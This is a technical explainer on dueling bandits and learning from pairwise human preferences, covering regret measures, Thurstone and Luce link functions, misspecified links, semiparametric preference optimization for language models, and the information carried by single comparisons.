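# Learning from corrupted pairwise human preferences with dueling bandits

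## Learning what someone prefers by asking them to choose between two options

In a dueling bandit problem, a computer program, called the learner, repeatedly shows a person two options, sees which one the person chooses, and tries to settle on the options the person values most. The learner never receives a score, only these choices. Its mistakes matter even while it is learning, because a person shown two poor options has nothing good to choose from in that round. Researchers apply the model to search engines, recommender systems and the training of language models.

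The name "dueling bandits" comes from gambling. A slot machine is also called a "one-armed bandit", and in the older multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler faces several machines whose average payouts are unknown. In each round, the gambler plays one machine and sees what it pays. Playing the machine with the best record so far (exploitation) earns well if the record reflects the machines' true averages. Trying another machine (exploration) may earn less now but could reveal a better one. In a dueling bandit problem, the gambler faces the same tradeoff but plays two machines in each round and learns only which of them did better.

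### One round

Suppose a food-delivery app can recommend three restaurants, A, B and C. For the person using it, each has a utility, a hidden number that says how much the person values it: 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The app has the list but not the numbers. Each of the T rounds then goes like this:

1. The learner picks two options, using whatever it has seen in earlier rounds. It may pick the same option twice.
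2. The person looks at the pair and chooses one.
3. The learner records a single bit, 1 if the person chose the first option and 0 if the second.
4. The learner updates its estimates, and the next round begins.

Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, still use essentially this protocol, seventeen years after the first papers. They also make the usual assumption that in step 2 the person sometimes chooses the option with the lower utility. The probability of choosing the higher-utility option is σ(Δ), where Δ is the difference in utility between the two options and σ is an increasing function called the link function. With the most common link function, σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), the person picks B over C about 73% of the time (Δ = 1) and A over C about 88% of the time (Δ = 2). One answer is therefore weak evidence, so the learner has to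 ask many times. It also never finds out the utilities themselves, because adding 100 to all three would leave every choice probability unchanged.

### Why choices and not scores

The dueling bandits problem began with search engines. In *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue and Joachims (2009) wanted a search engine to improve from its users' behaviour. Paying experts to grade documents is expensive, and the grades don't reflect who is searching or why. Raw click counts are also misleading, since people tend to click on whatever is near the top. Comparisons are easier to get. The engine mixes the results of two ranking functions into one list, and the clicks indicate which function the user prefers. The learner searches a continuous space of ranking functions and tries to find a good one without showing users clearly bad results along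 the way.

*The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, a companion paper from the same year by Yue, Broder and colleagues, narrowed the problem to a fixed list of K options. Its standard example is an intranet search system newly installed for a customer. The system has K ready-made ranking functions, one of which suits that customer's documents best. The paper also mentions the taste of food and the attractiveness of products, where absolute payoffs have no natural scale but people can easily say which of two things they like more.

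People can make fewer errors when they compare two items directly than when they score each one, even though two scores should contain everything a comparison does and more. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each task had 100 workers, who were randomly assigned either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then turned the numerical answers into comparisons and counted errors. Direct comparisons were faster and had a lower error rate in all seven tasks, so people evidently do not compare two things by first scoring each one. For distances between cities, the error rate was 17% for direct comparisons and 46% for comparisons derived from numbers. For the areas of circles, the rates were 6% and 18%.

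The advantage of comparisons was sometimes small. For advertising taglines, where no true answer exists and "error" meant disagreement among workers, the error rate was 29% for comparisons and 31% for ratings. In the spelling task, where workers judged which of two texts had more mistakes, even comparisons were wrong 40% of the time. A comparison also yields only one bit, while a rating from 0 to 100 yields much more, so less noise per answer does not guarantee a better final estimate. Shah and colleagues concluded that comparisons give better estimates when their noise is low enough, and recommended first measuring the noise on a few questions with known answers.

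Newer evidence also favours pairwise choices for expert work. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers judge machine-written answers to 30 legal tasks, both by scoring them against a checklist and by choosing between pairs. The researchers had produced the answers at three intended levels of quality. Rankings built from the lawyers' choices had a mean rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, against 0.150 for the checklist scores, and the choices took less than half the time. The gap was much narrower on a measure that takes judgments one by one, 0.669 against 0.542, so a good part of the benefit appears only after many choices are pooled. Both measures also assume that the answers' quality matched what the researchers intended. In a smaller experiment with image captions, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found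 comparisons faster and somewhat more consistent between raters than direct ratings.

Although each choice gives only a single bit of information, Ben Yahmed and colleagues proved that, under the link function above, learning from choices is as statistically efficient as learning from directly observed rewards in the part of the loss that dominates over many rounds. Another term matters over fewer rounds and can be large when some choices are nearly certain.

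### Regret

Researchers measure a learner's performance by its regret, which is its total shortfall over T rounds compared with a learner that knew the best option from the start and showed only that option. There is little disagreement about how to calculate the shortfall when the learner shows one option per round, but researchers define it in several ways when the learner shows two.

Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, define regret as the sum of the utility lost by both options. Ben Yahmed and colleagues take half that sum, as do Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*. Weak regret counts only the utility lost by the better option of the pair. Ailon and colleagues also define a version that counts only the utility lost by the option the person ends up with. Yue and Joachims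 measure the loss in choice probability instead of utility. For each option shown, they take the probability that the best option would be chosen over it and subtract one half, then add the two results. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, use the same measure.

For the three restaurants, a single round costs the following.

| Measure | Learner shows B and C | Learner shows A and C | Learner shows A and A |
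|---|---|---|---|
| Utility lost by both options | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 |
| Half that sum | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility lost by the better option only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Utility lost by the chosen option, on average | 1.27 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Loss in choice probability | 0.23 + 0.38 = 0.61 | 0 + 0.38 = 0.38 | 0 |

The entry 0.61 is the sum of σ(1) − 1/2 = 0.23 for B and σ(2) − 1/2 = 0.38 for C. In the search setting, where users differ, 0.23 means that 73% of users would rather have had the best option than B, which is 23 percentage points above half.

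The factor of two between the sum and the half-sum is harmless, but choice probability and utility can differ by much more. A restaurant with utility −10 would fall short by 12 in utility but by just under 0.5 in choice probability, because an option cannot do worse than lose every time. If utility differences stay within a fixed range, each measure is at most a constant multiple of the other, so a guarantee for one carries over to the other, possibly with a large constant.

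The definition of "strong regret" varies between papers. Yue, Broder and colleagues use it to mean the sum of both losses. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, a survey by Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), defines it as the larger of the two. In *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret*, Chen and Frazier (2017) mostly use it to mean the number of rounds in which the learner did not show the best option as both choices.

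However regret is measured, the usual aim is for it to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that the average regret per round goes to zero. For example, if regret grows like √T, a hundred times as many rounds lead to ten times the regret, so the average per round falls to a tenth.

### Trying options and using the best one

In an ordinary bandit problem, a gambler who plays the best machine still learns something about it. In a dueling bandit problem, the learner can avoid loss on the summed measure only by showing the best option, A, against itself. Ailon and colleagues observe that the answer is then a fair coin toss with no information in it. A real app would show A only once. To learn anything, the learner must show two different options, and because at least one of them is not the best, every informative round adds to the loss on the summed measure.

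When the learner shows someone restaurants B and C, its regret is the gap between A and B plus the gap between A and C, but the answer gives direct information only about the gap between B and C. The learner therefore cannot observe its own regret. Sui, Zoghi and colleagues make the same point with a worked table of probabilities in *Advancements in Dueling Bandits*.

Yue, Broder and colleagues dealt with the dilemma by splitting the rounds into two phases. The learner first explores until it has identified the best option with probability at least 1 − 1/T, then compares that option with itself in every remaining round. A wrong identification adds at most 1 per round to the regret, measured in choice probability, over at most T rounds. Because this happens with probability at most 1/T, it adds no more than 1 to the expected regret. The rest of the regret comes from exploring. A drawback of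 this method is that the learner must know T in advance.

How serious the dilemma is depends on the measure of regret. With weak regret, the learner can keep its favourite in one slot and experiment with the other, and the experiments add no regret if the favourite is the best option. Chen and Frazier used this to build an algorithm whose expected weak regret stays below a fixed bound however long it runs, although the bound grows quickly when some options are nearly tied. Yue, Broder and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do this for summed regret, which in the worst case must grow at least in proportion to K log T. Busa-Fekete and colleagues had given the choice of measure less weight because most algorithms look for the best option as fast as they can under either one. That describes those algorithms fairly, but Chen and Frazier's result is a good reason not to treat the measures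 as interchangeable.

The right measure of regret depends on the application. Chen and Frazier suggest weak regret for restaurant recommendations, since a diner who sees their favourite restaurant loses nothing by also seeing another. When a search page mixes results from two rankings, the worse ranking takes up space that the better one could have filled, so the losses from both rankings should count.

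### Preferences without utilities

Some papers drop utilities and assume only a probability, for each pair of options, that one beats the other. The best option is then usually defined as the Condorcet winner, a term from voting theory for an option that beats every other option more than half the time. When options do have utilities, the one with the highest utility is the Condorcet winner, because σ(Δ) is above one half whenever Δ is positive. Regret in choice probability is defined as before, with the Condorcet winner as the best option.

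But there may be no such option. In an example from Sui and colleagues, A beats B 53% of the time, B beats C 53% of the time, and C beats A 52% of the time. No utilities could produce this, because A's utility would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

A cycle can arise even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose one person ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. If each answer comes from one of the three at random, A beats B two times in three, B beats C two times in three, and C beats A two times in three. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that with three or more people the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of options grows. Their theorem assumes that people's rankings come from a particular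 random model, so it doesn't establish how common cycles are among real people, but it is a reason not to assume that there are none.

When there is no Condorcet winner, researchers use other definitions of the best option. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) measures regret against the option that beats the largest number of others. Such an option always exists, though in the three-way cycle all the options tie. Another definition uses the Borda score, which is an option's probability of beating another option drawn at random. The option with the highest Borda score can differ from the Condorcet winner even when there is one. If A beats B and C 51% of the time each, and B always beats C, then A is the Condorcet winner with a Borda score of 0.51, but B scores (0.49 + 1)/2 = 0.745. An algorithm that ranks options by their overall share of wins would choose B, which is why finding the Condorcet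 winner takes special methods, according to *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (2013).

### Language models and corrupted choices

Developers of language models also collect pairwise choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses to a prompt, and the developer fits a reward model, a program that scores each response so that differences in score predict people's choices. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. The score serves as a utility, and Liu and colleagues show that no reward model can reproduce majority preferences that contain a cycle. In the simplest version, the comparisons come from a stored collection, so no learner chooses the next pair.

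All of this assumes that the learner receives the person's own choice, made with the probability that the utilities imply. A choice is corrupted when that assumption fails. When Δ = 1, the link function already gives a 27% chance that the person picks C over B, so picking C at that rate is not corruption. Di and colleagues study an adversary who sees the true answer and can report its opposite. Cheng and colleagues study people who misjudge how much they value the options, so their choice probabilities depend on Δ plus an error. In the example above, an error of 0.2 in B's favour raises its chance of beating C from 73% to 77%, whereas an adversary who controls the answer in that round can ensure that B loses.

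## How a difference in utility becomes a probability of choice

For options a and b with utilities u(a) and u(b), the person picks a with probability σ(u(a) − u(b)). The link function σ has to increase, and σ(x) + σ(−x) has to equal 1, because exactly one of the two options wins. Plenty of curves meet those conditions, but most papers use one of these:

- the logistic link, σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), which gives the Bradley-Terry model
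- the normal link, σ(Δ) = Φ(Δ/√2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z
- the linear link, σ(Δ) = (1 + Δ)/2, for utilities between 0 and 1

### Noise added to each utility

People who compare the same two things repeatedly, such as two handwriting specimens, don't always give the same answer. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone supposed that the perceived value of each specimen fluctuates around a typical value, and that the person picks whichever seems better at that moment. If the typical values are u(a) and u(b), the person compares u(a) + X with u(b) + Y, where X and Y are random noise, and picks the larger. Option a therefore wins whenever Y − X is less than Δ, so the link is the cumulative distribution function of Y − X.

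If X and Y are independent normal variables with standard deviation 1, their difference is normal with standard deviation √2, so the link is Φ(Δ/√2). Thurstone used the formula in reverse. If 76% of judgments favour a, the matching normal score is about 0.707, and multiplying by √2 gives a utility difference of 1. This is the simplest of his five cases and assumes that every option's perceived value fluctuates by the same amount. He recommended it only for rather coarse measurement.

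The logistic link comes from noise with a double exponential distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability that X is at most x is exp(−e^(−x)). The derivation is short:

1. Hold X fixed at x, and write s for e^(−x). Option a wins if Y is below x + Δ, which has probability exp(−s·e^(−Δ)).
2. When X varies, s has the density e^(−s) on the positive numbers.
3. Averaging the probability in step 1 over s means integrating exp(−s(1 + e^(−Δ))) from zero to infinity. The answer is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)).

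The linear link arises if, in each round, the person likes each option independently with probability equal to its utility, picks the one they like if there is only one, and tosses a coin otherwise. Then a wins with probability u(a)(1 − u(b)) + ½[u(a)u(b) + (1 − u(a))(1 − u(b))], which simplifies to (1 + Δ)/2. Adding independent noise from the same distribution to both utilities can't produce this link, because the difference between the two noise terms would have to be uniform between −1 and 1, and the difference between two independent draws from one distribution never is. (The Fourier transform of such a difference is never negative, while that of the uniform distribution sometimes is.) The linear link is attractive mainly because it is convenient. If a win for a counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the average score is exactly Δ, and Ailon and colleagues relied on this when they reduced dueling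 bandits to ordinary ones.

The table gives the probability that the option with the higher utility wins. Because the unit of utility is arbitrary, the last two columns show the normal and linear links rescaled to agree with the logistic link for very small differences in utility.

| Δ | Logistic | Normal | Linear | Normal, stretched | Linear, stretched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
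| 0.5 | 62.2% | 63.8% | 75% | 62.3% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 76.0% | 100% | 73.5% | 75% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 92.1% | out of range | 89.5% | 100% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.98% | out of range | 99.9% | out of range |

Once the normal link is stretched, it never differs from the logistic link by as much as two percentage points. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) reports that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce had already published a table showing how close they are. An experimenter with a few hundred choices per pair would struggle to tell them apart. In the tails, however, the relative difference is large, and at Δ = 5 the worse option wins about eight times as often under the logistic link as under the stretched normal one.

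### What the model rules out

Since only the difference in utility matters, some of the model's predictions don't depend on the link. If a beats b exactly as often as c beats d, the two differences in utility are equal, and rearranging the equation shows that a beats c exactly as often as b beats d.

When some options are harder to judge than others, two pairs can have the same choice probability but unequal differences in utility. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three specimens, A, B and C. The standard deviation of perceived quality is 1.5 times as large for B as for A, and 1.5 times as large for C as for B. B is better than A by one of A's standard deviations, and C is better than B by one of B's. People prefer B to A and C to B equally often, 71% of the time, but the second difference in quality is 1.5 times the first.

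The model also makes choices stochastically transitive. Suppose a beats b at least half the time and b beats c at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity means that a then beats c at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity means that a beats c at least as often as a beats b, and at least as often as b beats c. Both hold because the utility difference between a and c is the sum of the other two differences. Neither of those is negative, so the sum is at least as large as either one, and since σ is increasing, a larger difference gives a higher probability of winning.

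The logistic link also fixes the exact probability. The odds that a beats b are e^Δ to 1, and because differences in utility add along a chain, the odds multiply. Suppose A beats B two times in three (odds of 2 to 1) and B beats C three times in four (3 to 1). Then A beats C with odds of 6 to 1, or 85.7% of the time. Utilities of 0 for C, ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for B and ln 6 ≈ 1.79 for A produce these odds. From the same two results, the normal link gives A an 86.5% chance of beating C, and the linear link gives 91.7%.

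Suppose A beats C only 80% of the time. The odds are then 4 to 1 instead of the 6 to 1 expected under the logistic model, so that model is wrong, but some other increasing link would fit because 80% is still more than 75%. If A beats C only 70% of the time, strong transitivity fails and no increasing link fits, even though A still usually beats both B and C, and B still usually beats C.

An equivalent test is that, under the logistic link, the probability that A beats B, times the probability that B beats C, times the probability that C beats A, must equal the product of the probabilities of the three opposite results. If A beats C 85.7% of the time, both products are 1/14. If A beats C 80% of the time, they are 1/10 and 1/15. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* extends this test to data in which people sometimes choose from more than two options and the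 experimenter has not tried every possible set of options.

Comparisons can follow the logistic link even if nobody has noisy utilities. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that this happens whenever the winners and losers come independently from two fixed distributions. Suppose a developer takes every "good" response from one generator and every "bad" response from another. Let h(a) be the probability that the good generator produces response a, divided by the probability that the bad one does. Among pairs of a and b, the odds that a has the "good" label are h(a)/h(b), so the logistic model holds exactly, with ln h(a) as the utility. A perfect fit to such data shows how the two generators differ, but that difference may not be something anyone values.

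### Luce's choice axiom

Luce derived the logistic link in 1959 without mentioning noise. His choice axiom implies that the ratio of the probability of choosing a to that of choosing b is the same in every set that contains both. Each option can therefore be given a positive weight, so that a person chooses it with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight of the set. If the weights of a and b are e^u(a) and e^u(b), a person chooses a over b with probability e^u(a)/(e^u(a) + e^u(b)), which is the logistic link.

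Double exponential noise gives the same probabilities as Luce's choice axiom for sets of every size, a result Yellott credits to Holman and Marley. Yellott proved that other noise distributions also match the axiom for pairs, so we cannot establish from pairwise choices alone, however many we collect, that the noise is double exponential. When people also choose among three options, only double exponential noise agrees with the axiom.

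Yellott also found a weaker principle that only double exponential noise guarantees. If someone choosing between coffee, tea and milk is instead offered k identical cups of each, the total probability of choosing coffee should not change. When each cup has its own independent noise, the person compares the best of k draws for each drink. With double exponential noise, taking the best of k draws shifts every drink's distribution by the same amount, ln k, so the comparison between drinks stays the same.

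The axiom gives implausible probabilities when only one option has copies, as the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out. Suppose a diner is equally likely to order from a pizza place and a sushi place, and the app then adds a second branch of the pizza place. Under the axiom, the diner now picks each of the three a third of the time, so the probability of sushi drops from one half to one third. But a diner who first decides between pizza and sushi would still order sushi half the time.

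The same problem arises even if the learner only shows pairs and never offers the two branches and the sushi place together. Suppose the second branch is slightly cheaper. Because the branches differ only in price, the diner picks the cheaper one 95% of the time. Against the sushi place, the diner picks the first branch 50% of the time and the cheaper branch 52%. In the utility model, the 50% means that the first branch and the sushi place have equal utility, so the cheaper branch should beat both equally often, and no link function can fit both 95% and 52%.

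The mistake is to assume that the noise is independent across the two branches. A craving for pizza raises the perceived value of both and cancels out when the diner compares them. Thurstone's general law accounts for this by including a correlation between the two fluctuations, and a correlation of about 0.999 between the branches would reproduce these numbers. He gave the example of a judge in a generous mood who overrates both specimens. In his simpler cases he set the correlation to zero, because the full equation took too much arithmetic for a long list of specimens and he thought zero was a safe assumption for things as complex as handwriting. Almost all work on dueling bandits also leaves out the correlation.

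### Fitting the wrong curve

Thurstone assumed a normal distribution only tentatively. He suggested trying others, and thought that finding the right one might be the most fundamental discovery yet made in psychological measurement. Modern learners usually assume a logistic link without testing it, and this assumption can be wrong. For example, the noise in people's judgments may follow a different distribution, and even random flips in their answers effectively change the link.

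Suppose the true link is Φ(Δ/√2) and the learner has enough data to know every choice probability exactly. If it converts those probabilities to utility differences using the logistic link, it will estimate true differences of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 as 0.57, 1.15, 2.46 and 8.50. The ratio of estimated to true difference rises from 1.13 to 1.70, so the learner overestimates large differences relative to small ones, which a change of unit cannot correct.

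That can change a decision. Suppose A, B and C have true utilities of 6, 5 and 0, and the learner compares A with B and B with C. It infers utilities of 9.65, 8.50 and 0. It must then choose between always recommending B and a gamble that recommends A 85% of the time and C 15% of the time. The gamble is better, with an average true utility of 5.1 against 5 for B. But its average inferred utility is 8.21, against 8.50 for B, so it looks worse to the learner.

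If the learner assumes the wrong link, the utilities it infers also depend on which pairs it shows. Suppose the true link is linear and the utilities are 0.8, 0.4 and 0, so that A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. A logistic fit puts the difference between A and C at 1.69 if the data contain only the A–B and B–C pairs, at 2.20 if they contain only A–C, and at 1.94 if all three pairs are equally common. Pukdee and colleagues explain that when no logistic model is right, the fit converges to the one closest to the true choice probabilities, as measured by a KL divergence that weights each pair by how often it occurs. These weights are fixed in a stored dataset, but a dueling bandit learner picks its own pairs, so its inferred utilities can drift as the mix of pairs changes.

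Even the order of the options can come out wrong. Give A, B, C and D true utilities of 0.84, 0.80, 0.42 and 0, again with the linear link, and suppose the data contain no direct comparison of A and B:

| Pair in the data | True difference | Share of wins | Difference inferred from the logistic link |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 0.42 | 71% | 0.90 |
| C over D | 0.42 | 71% | 0.90 |
| B over D | 0.80 | 90% | 2.20 |

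The logistic fit puts A at 1.79 and B at 2.20, relative to D. It predicts that B would beat A 60% of the time, but A would actually win 52% of the time. The data and the consistency of the preferences are both perfect, so the error comes entirely from using the wrong curve to infer the differences that are added along the chain.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) warns about a misspecified link using a similar example, with four responses in two groups. The average log-odds of choices between the groups favour the first group, but a logistic fit gives the second group the higher average utility. However, no utilities would reproduce these choices under any link, because the choices form a cycle. The second response beats the fourth 98% of the time, the fourth beats the third 94% of the time, and the third beats the second 64% of the time.

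### What remains when the link is unknown

A learner that doesn't know the link can still use the fact that one option wins more than half its comparisons with another exactly when its utility is higher. It can therefore order two options by comparing them directly. It can also infer that a is better than c if a usually beats b and b usually beats c. In the example with A, B, C and D, the learner can't tell from the data whether A or B is better without knowing the link, but it can find out by comparing the two directly.

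We can learn little about the sizes of the differences in utility from win rates alone. The win rates of 2/3, 3/4 and 6/7 among the three options above fit utilities of 2.5, 1.5 and 0 with a suitable increasing link, but they also fit utilities of 101, 100 and 0 with a different one. The only thing we can infer about the sizes is that the gap between B and C is larger than the gap between A and B. Not knowing more may not matter for a dueling bandit learner that only has to find the best option in a list, but it does matter for one that averages utilities, as in the gamble above.

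*Sign-SZPO* (2025) presents a reinforcement learning method that does not need the link function. The learner estimates only which of two courses of action is better, not by how much, and uses those signs to improve its behaviour. The paper describes recovering the true numerical reward without the link function as difficult, if not impossible.

Another approach is to learn the curve along with the utilities. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, first fits utilities with the logistic link. The algorithm then sorts the pairs by their fitted difference and merges neighbouring groups wherever the observed win rate fails to rise, giving each merged group its average, until the rates increase throughout. It joins these rates into a new link and refits the utilities with it. Each pass lowers the training error or leaves it unchanged, but the algorithm may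 settle on a solution that isn't the best one. The fitted link can also be flat around zero, so that options the data can't separate are treated as tied. Yamasaki reports better predictions and rankings on simulated data and on results from English football, American baseball and men's tennis. Even when the predictions improve, the fitted differences may not be the true ones.

### Learning a policy without the link

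Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, avoids the problem by seeking a policy instead of utilities. A language model produces a response y to a prompt x, and a policy gives the probability of each response. The aim is to find the policy with the highest average utility among those within a set distance of a reference policy, usually the model before this training. The choices follow σ(Δ), where σ is unknown except that it is a cumulative distribution function.

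When distance means KL divergence and the limit binds, the best policy gives each response its reference probability multiplied by e^(u(x,y)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, where β is a positive number that depends on the limit. A response's log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under this policy to its probability under the reference. It equals u(x,y)/β minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. For two responses to the same prompt the constant cancels, so the difference between their log-ratios, which Kallus calls the index, equals Δ/β.

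The probability of a choice is therefore an increasing function of the index. The learner knows neither the scale β nor the curve σ, so it can absorb the scale into the unknown curve. Econometricians call this a single-index model because the probability depends on the pair only through one number, the index. The learner can compute the index for any candidate policy from that policy's probabilities, without a reward model. It then looks for the policy whose index best explains the choices through some increasing curve.

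The relative sizes of utility differences can still be recovered when the link is unknown, provided the data are rich enough and the same link applies to every person and every comparison. Suppose two policies explain the choices equally well. Then their indices t and t* satisfy t* = m(t) for some increasing function m. For any three responses to one prompt, each policy's index of the first against the third is the sum of its indices of the first against the second and the second against the third, so m(s + t) = m(s) + m(t). An increasing function with this property over a whole interval is a straight line through zero, so the two indices differ only in scale, which the distance limit fixes. The argument needs at least three possible responses and enough variety among prompts and responses for the indices to fill the interval, so it fails for a short list like the one in the 101, 100 and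 0 example.

Kallus's guarantees also assume that the class of policies under consideration contains the best one, that the indices are bounded, and that the comparisons cover the responses the reference policy produces. There are three learners:

- **PSPO** fits the best increasing curve for each candidate policy, by the same merging procedure that Yamasaki uses, and picks the policy with the highest likelihood.
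- **OSPO** estimates the probability of a choice at each value of the index by smoothing over comparisons with similar values. Small errors in this estimate have only a second-order effect on the policy.
- **RSPO** looks at two answered comparisons at a time. If the person chose the first response in one and the second response in the other, the index should be higher in the one where the first response won. The learner maximizes how often this holds.

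Kallus proves that PSPO's policy converges to the best one but gives no rate. For policy classes of limited complexity, the errors of OSPO and RSPO shrink roughly like 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, so four times the data halves the error. OSPO needs a sufficiently smooth curve for this. With richer classes, the two rates can differ greatly. In one case Kallus works out, OSPO's error falls like n^(−1/4) and RSPO's only like n^(−1/12), so halving RSPO's error takes 4,096 times the data. The theorems assume the learner finds the exact optimum. The versions that run on neural networks take gradient steps instead, and the practical RSPO replaces its counting objective with a smooth logistic one, so the guarantees don't directly apply to them.

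The experiments compare these learners with direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method that trains a policy on comparisons under the logistic link. The simulation had ten possible responses, and each learner saw 1,000 comparisons. The choices came from an even mixture of two steep logistic curves, one shifted left by s and the other right by s. At s = 0 the logistic assumption is correct, and a response with a utility advantage of 0.5 wins 88% of the time. At s = 1.5 the mixture is nearly flat in the middle, and the same advantage wins only 51% of the time. Over 1,000 repetitions, every method did well at s = 0, but DPO got worse as s grew. RSPO still did well under a small shift but got worse under larger ones, which Kallus attributes to its logistic objective. PSPO's performance was lower but roughly constant, and OSPO performed best throughout.

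The language-model test used Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, with 5,000 prompts. A separate reward model supplied the utilities, and the program drew simulated choices from a similar family of shifted curves. DPO again performed worse as the link moved away from the logistic. This time RSPO was the steadiest of the new methods, while OSPO and PSPO were noisy. Because the test had only four repetitions, Kallus advises reading the results only qualitatively.

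Both experiments used a wrong link by design, and at s = 1.5 it was badly wrong. They show that a badly wrong link hurts DPO and that the alternatives can handle one. They do not measure how far real people's choices depart from the logistic curve. If the true curve is normal rather than logistic, the table near the start of this section suggests there is little to gain from correcting the link except at large differences.

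The most important assumption is that a single link applies to every pair. It fails for Thurstone's specimens with unequal fluctuations and for the two pizza branches. Kallus lets the link differ from pair to pair, provided that equal utilities still give even odds. Outside very simple classes of policy, the learner then generally cannot recover the relative sizes of utility differences, as before. It can still find a policy that is best for some utility function with the right order within each pair, but that policy may not be best for the person's own utility function.

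## How much one comparison reveals about utility

Each answer reveals little about utility, even when it is uncorrupted and the learner knows the link function. Under the logistic link, an answer gives the most information about Δ when the two options are nearly tied, and almost none when their utilities are far apart.

### What choices can determine

A learner that knows every choice probability exactly can convert each one back into a utility difference. If it sets one option's utility to zero, it can calculate the others from these differences. It needs only enough pairs to connect all the options. It can't determine the absolute utilities, because only differences affect choices.

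A learner can't find the scale of the utilities from comparisons either. Suppose Ann's utilities for restaurants A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and she chooses according to the standard logistic link, σ(Δ), where Δ is the difference in utility. Ben's utilities are 4, 2 and 0, but his judgments are twice as noisy, so he chooses according to σ(Δ/2). Both pick B over C 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. No number of comparisons will show that Ben has stronger preferences and noisier judgments. A learner that assumes the standard link for both will give Ben the same utilities as Ann.

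This does no harm if the learner serves only Ben, because halving all his utilities changes neither his best option nor his best gamble. It matters if the learner adds up different people's utilities, because someone who answers carelessly then looks like someone with weak preferences.

### The information in one answer

Fisher information measures how sharply an observation depends on an unknown number, in this case Δ. For a single answer, the calculation has three steps:

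1. Let y be 1 if the person chose the first option and 0 otherwise. The logarithm of the answer's probability is y ln σ(Δ) + (1 − y) ln(1 − σ(Δ)).
2. Its derivative with respect to Δ is σ'(Δ)(y − σ(Δ)) / [σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ))].
3. The Fisher information is the variance of that derivative. The variance of y is σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), so the information is σ'(Δ)² / [σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ))].

For the logistic link, σ'(Δ) equals σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), so the information equals the slope, σ'(Δ). When n is large, the best estimate of Δ from n answers about the same pair has a standard error of about 1/√(n × information).

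| Δ | Worse option wins | Information per answer | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.5 | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 | 400 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 0.197 | 20 | 509 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 0.105 | 38 | 952 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 0.0066 | 602 | 15,042 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 0.000045 | 88,000 | 2.2 million |

At Δ = 5 the worse option wins about once in 149 comparisons, and the learner needs roughly 100 of these upsets to estimate Δ to within 0.1. If it makes only 16 comparisons, there is a 90% chance that the better option wins them all. If it does, every large value of Δ fits the data almost equally well, and the best-fitting value is infinite. The link is so flat, or saturated, in this range that increasing Δ from 5 to 6 only raises the better option's chance of winning from 99.3% to 99.8%. Random flips reduce the information further, especially at large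 Δ.

Saturated pairs are the easiest to rank, even though their answers reveal little about the size of the utility difference Δ. At Δ = 5, a single answer identifies the better option 99.3% of the time. At Δ = 0.1, each answer carries almost the maximum information about Δ, but the learner needs about 1,600 answers before the standard error of its estimate falls to half of Δ.

A learner that does need the size of a utility difference can sometimes estimate it by comparing both options with a third. Suppose A is 5 units better than C, and B lies halfway between them. Estimating the difference between A and C to within 0.1 takes 15,042 direct comparisons, but only about 5,700 in total if they are split equally between A–B and B–C. This method relies on adding the two estimated differences, so it is also subject to errors from assuming the wrong curve.

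How much information a nearly certain choice carries also depends on the assumed link. Under the normal link, the information falls even faster, from 0.32 at Δ = 0 to 0.0015 at Δ = 5. Under the linear link, it is 1/(1 − Δ²), which rises as the choice becomes more certain, because the slope stays the same while the randomness shrinks. Saturation therefore comes from the flat tails of the assumed link, which are the hardest part of the curve to check against data.

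### Why regret bounds grew with 1/κ

The constant κ is the smallest slope of the link over all possible utility differences. If utilities lie between −5 and 5, the largest difference is 10. The logistic slope there is about 0.000045, so 1/κ is just over 22,000. More generally, 1/κ grows roughly like e^(2B) when utilities lie between −B and B.

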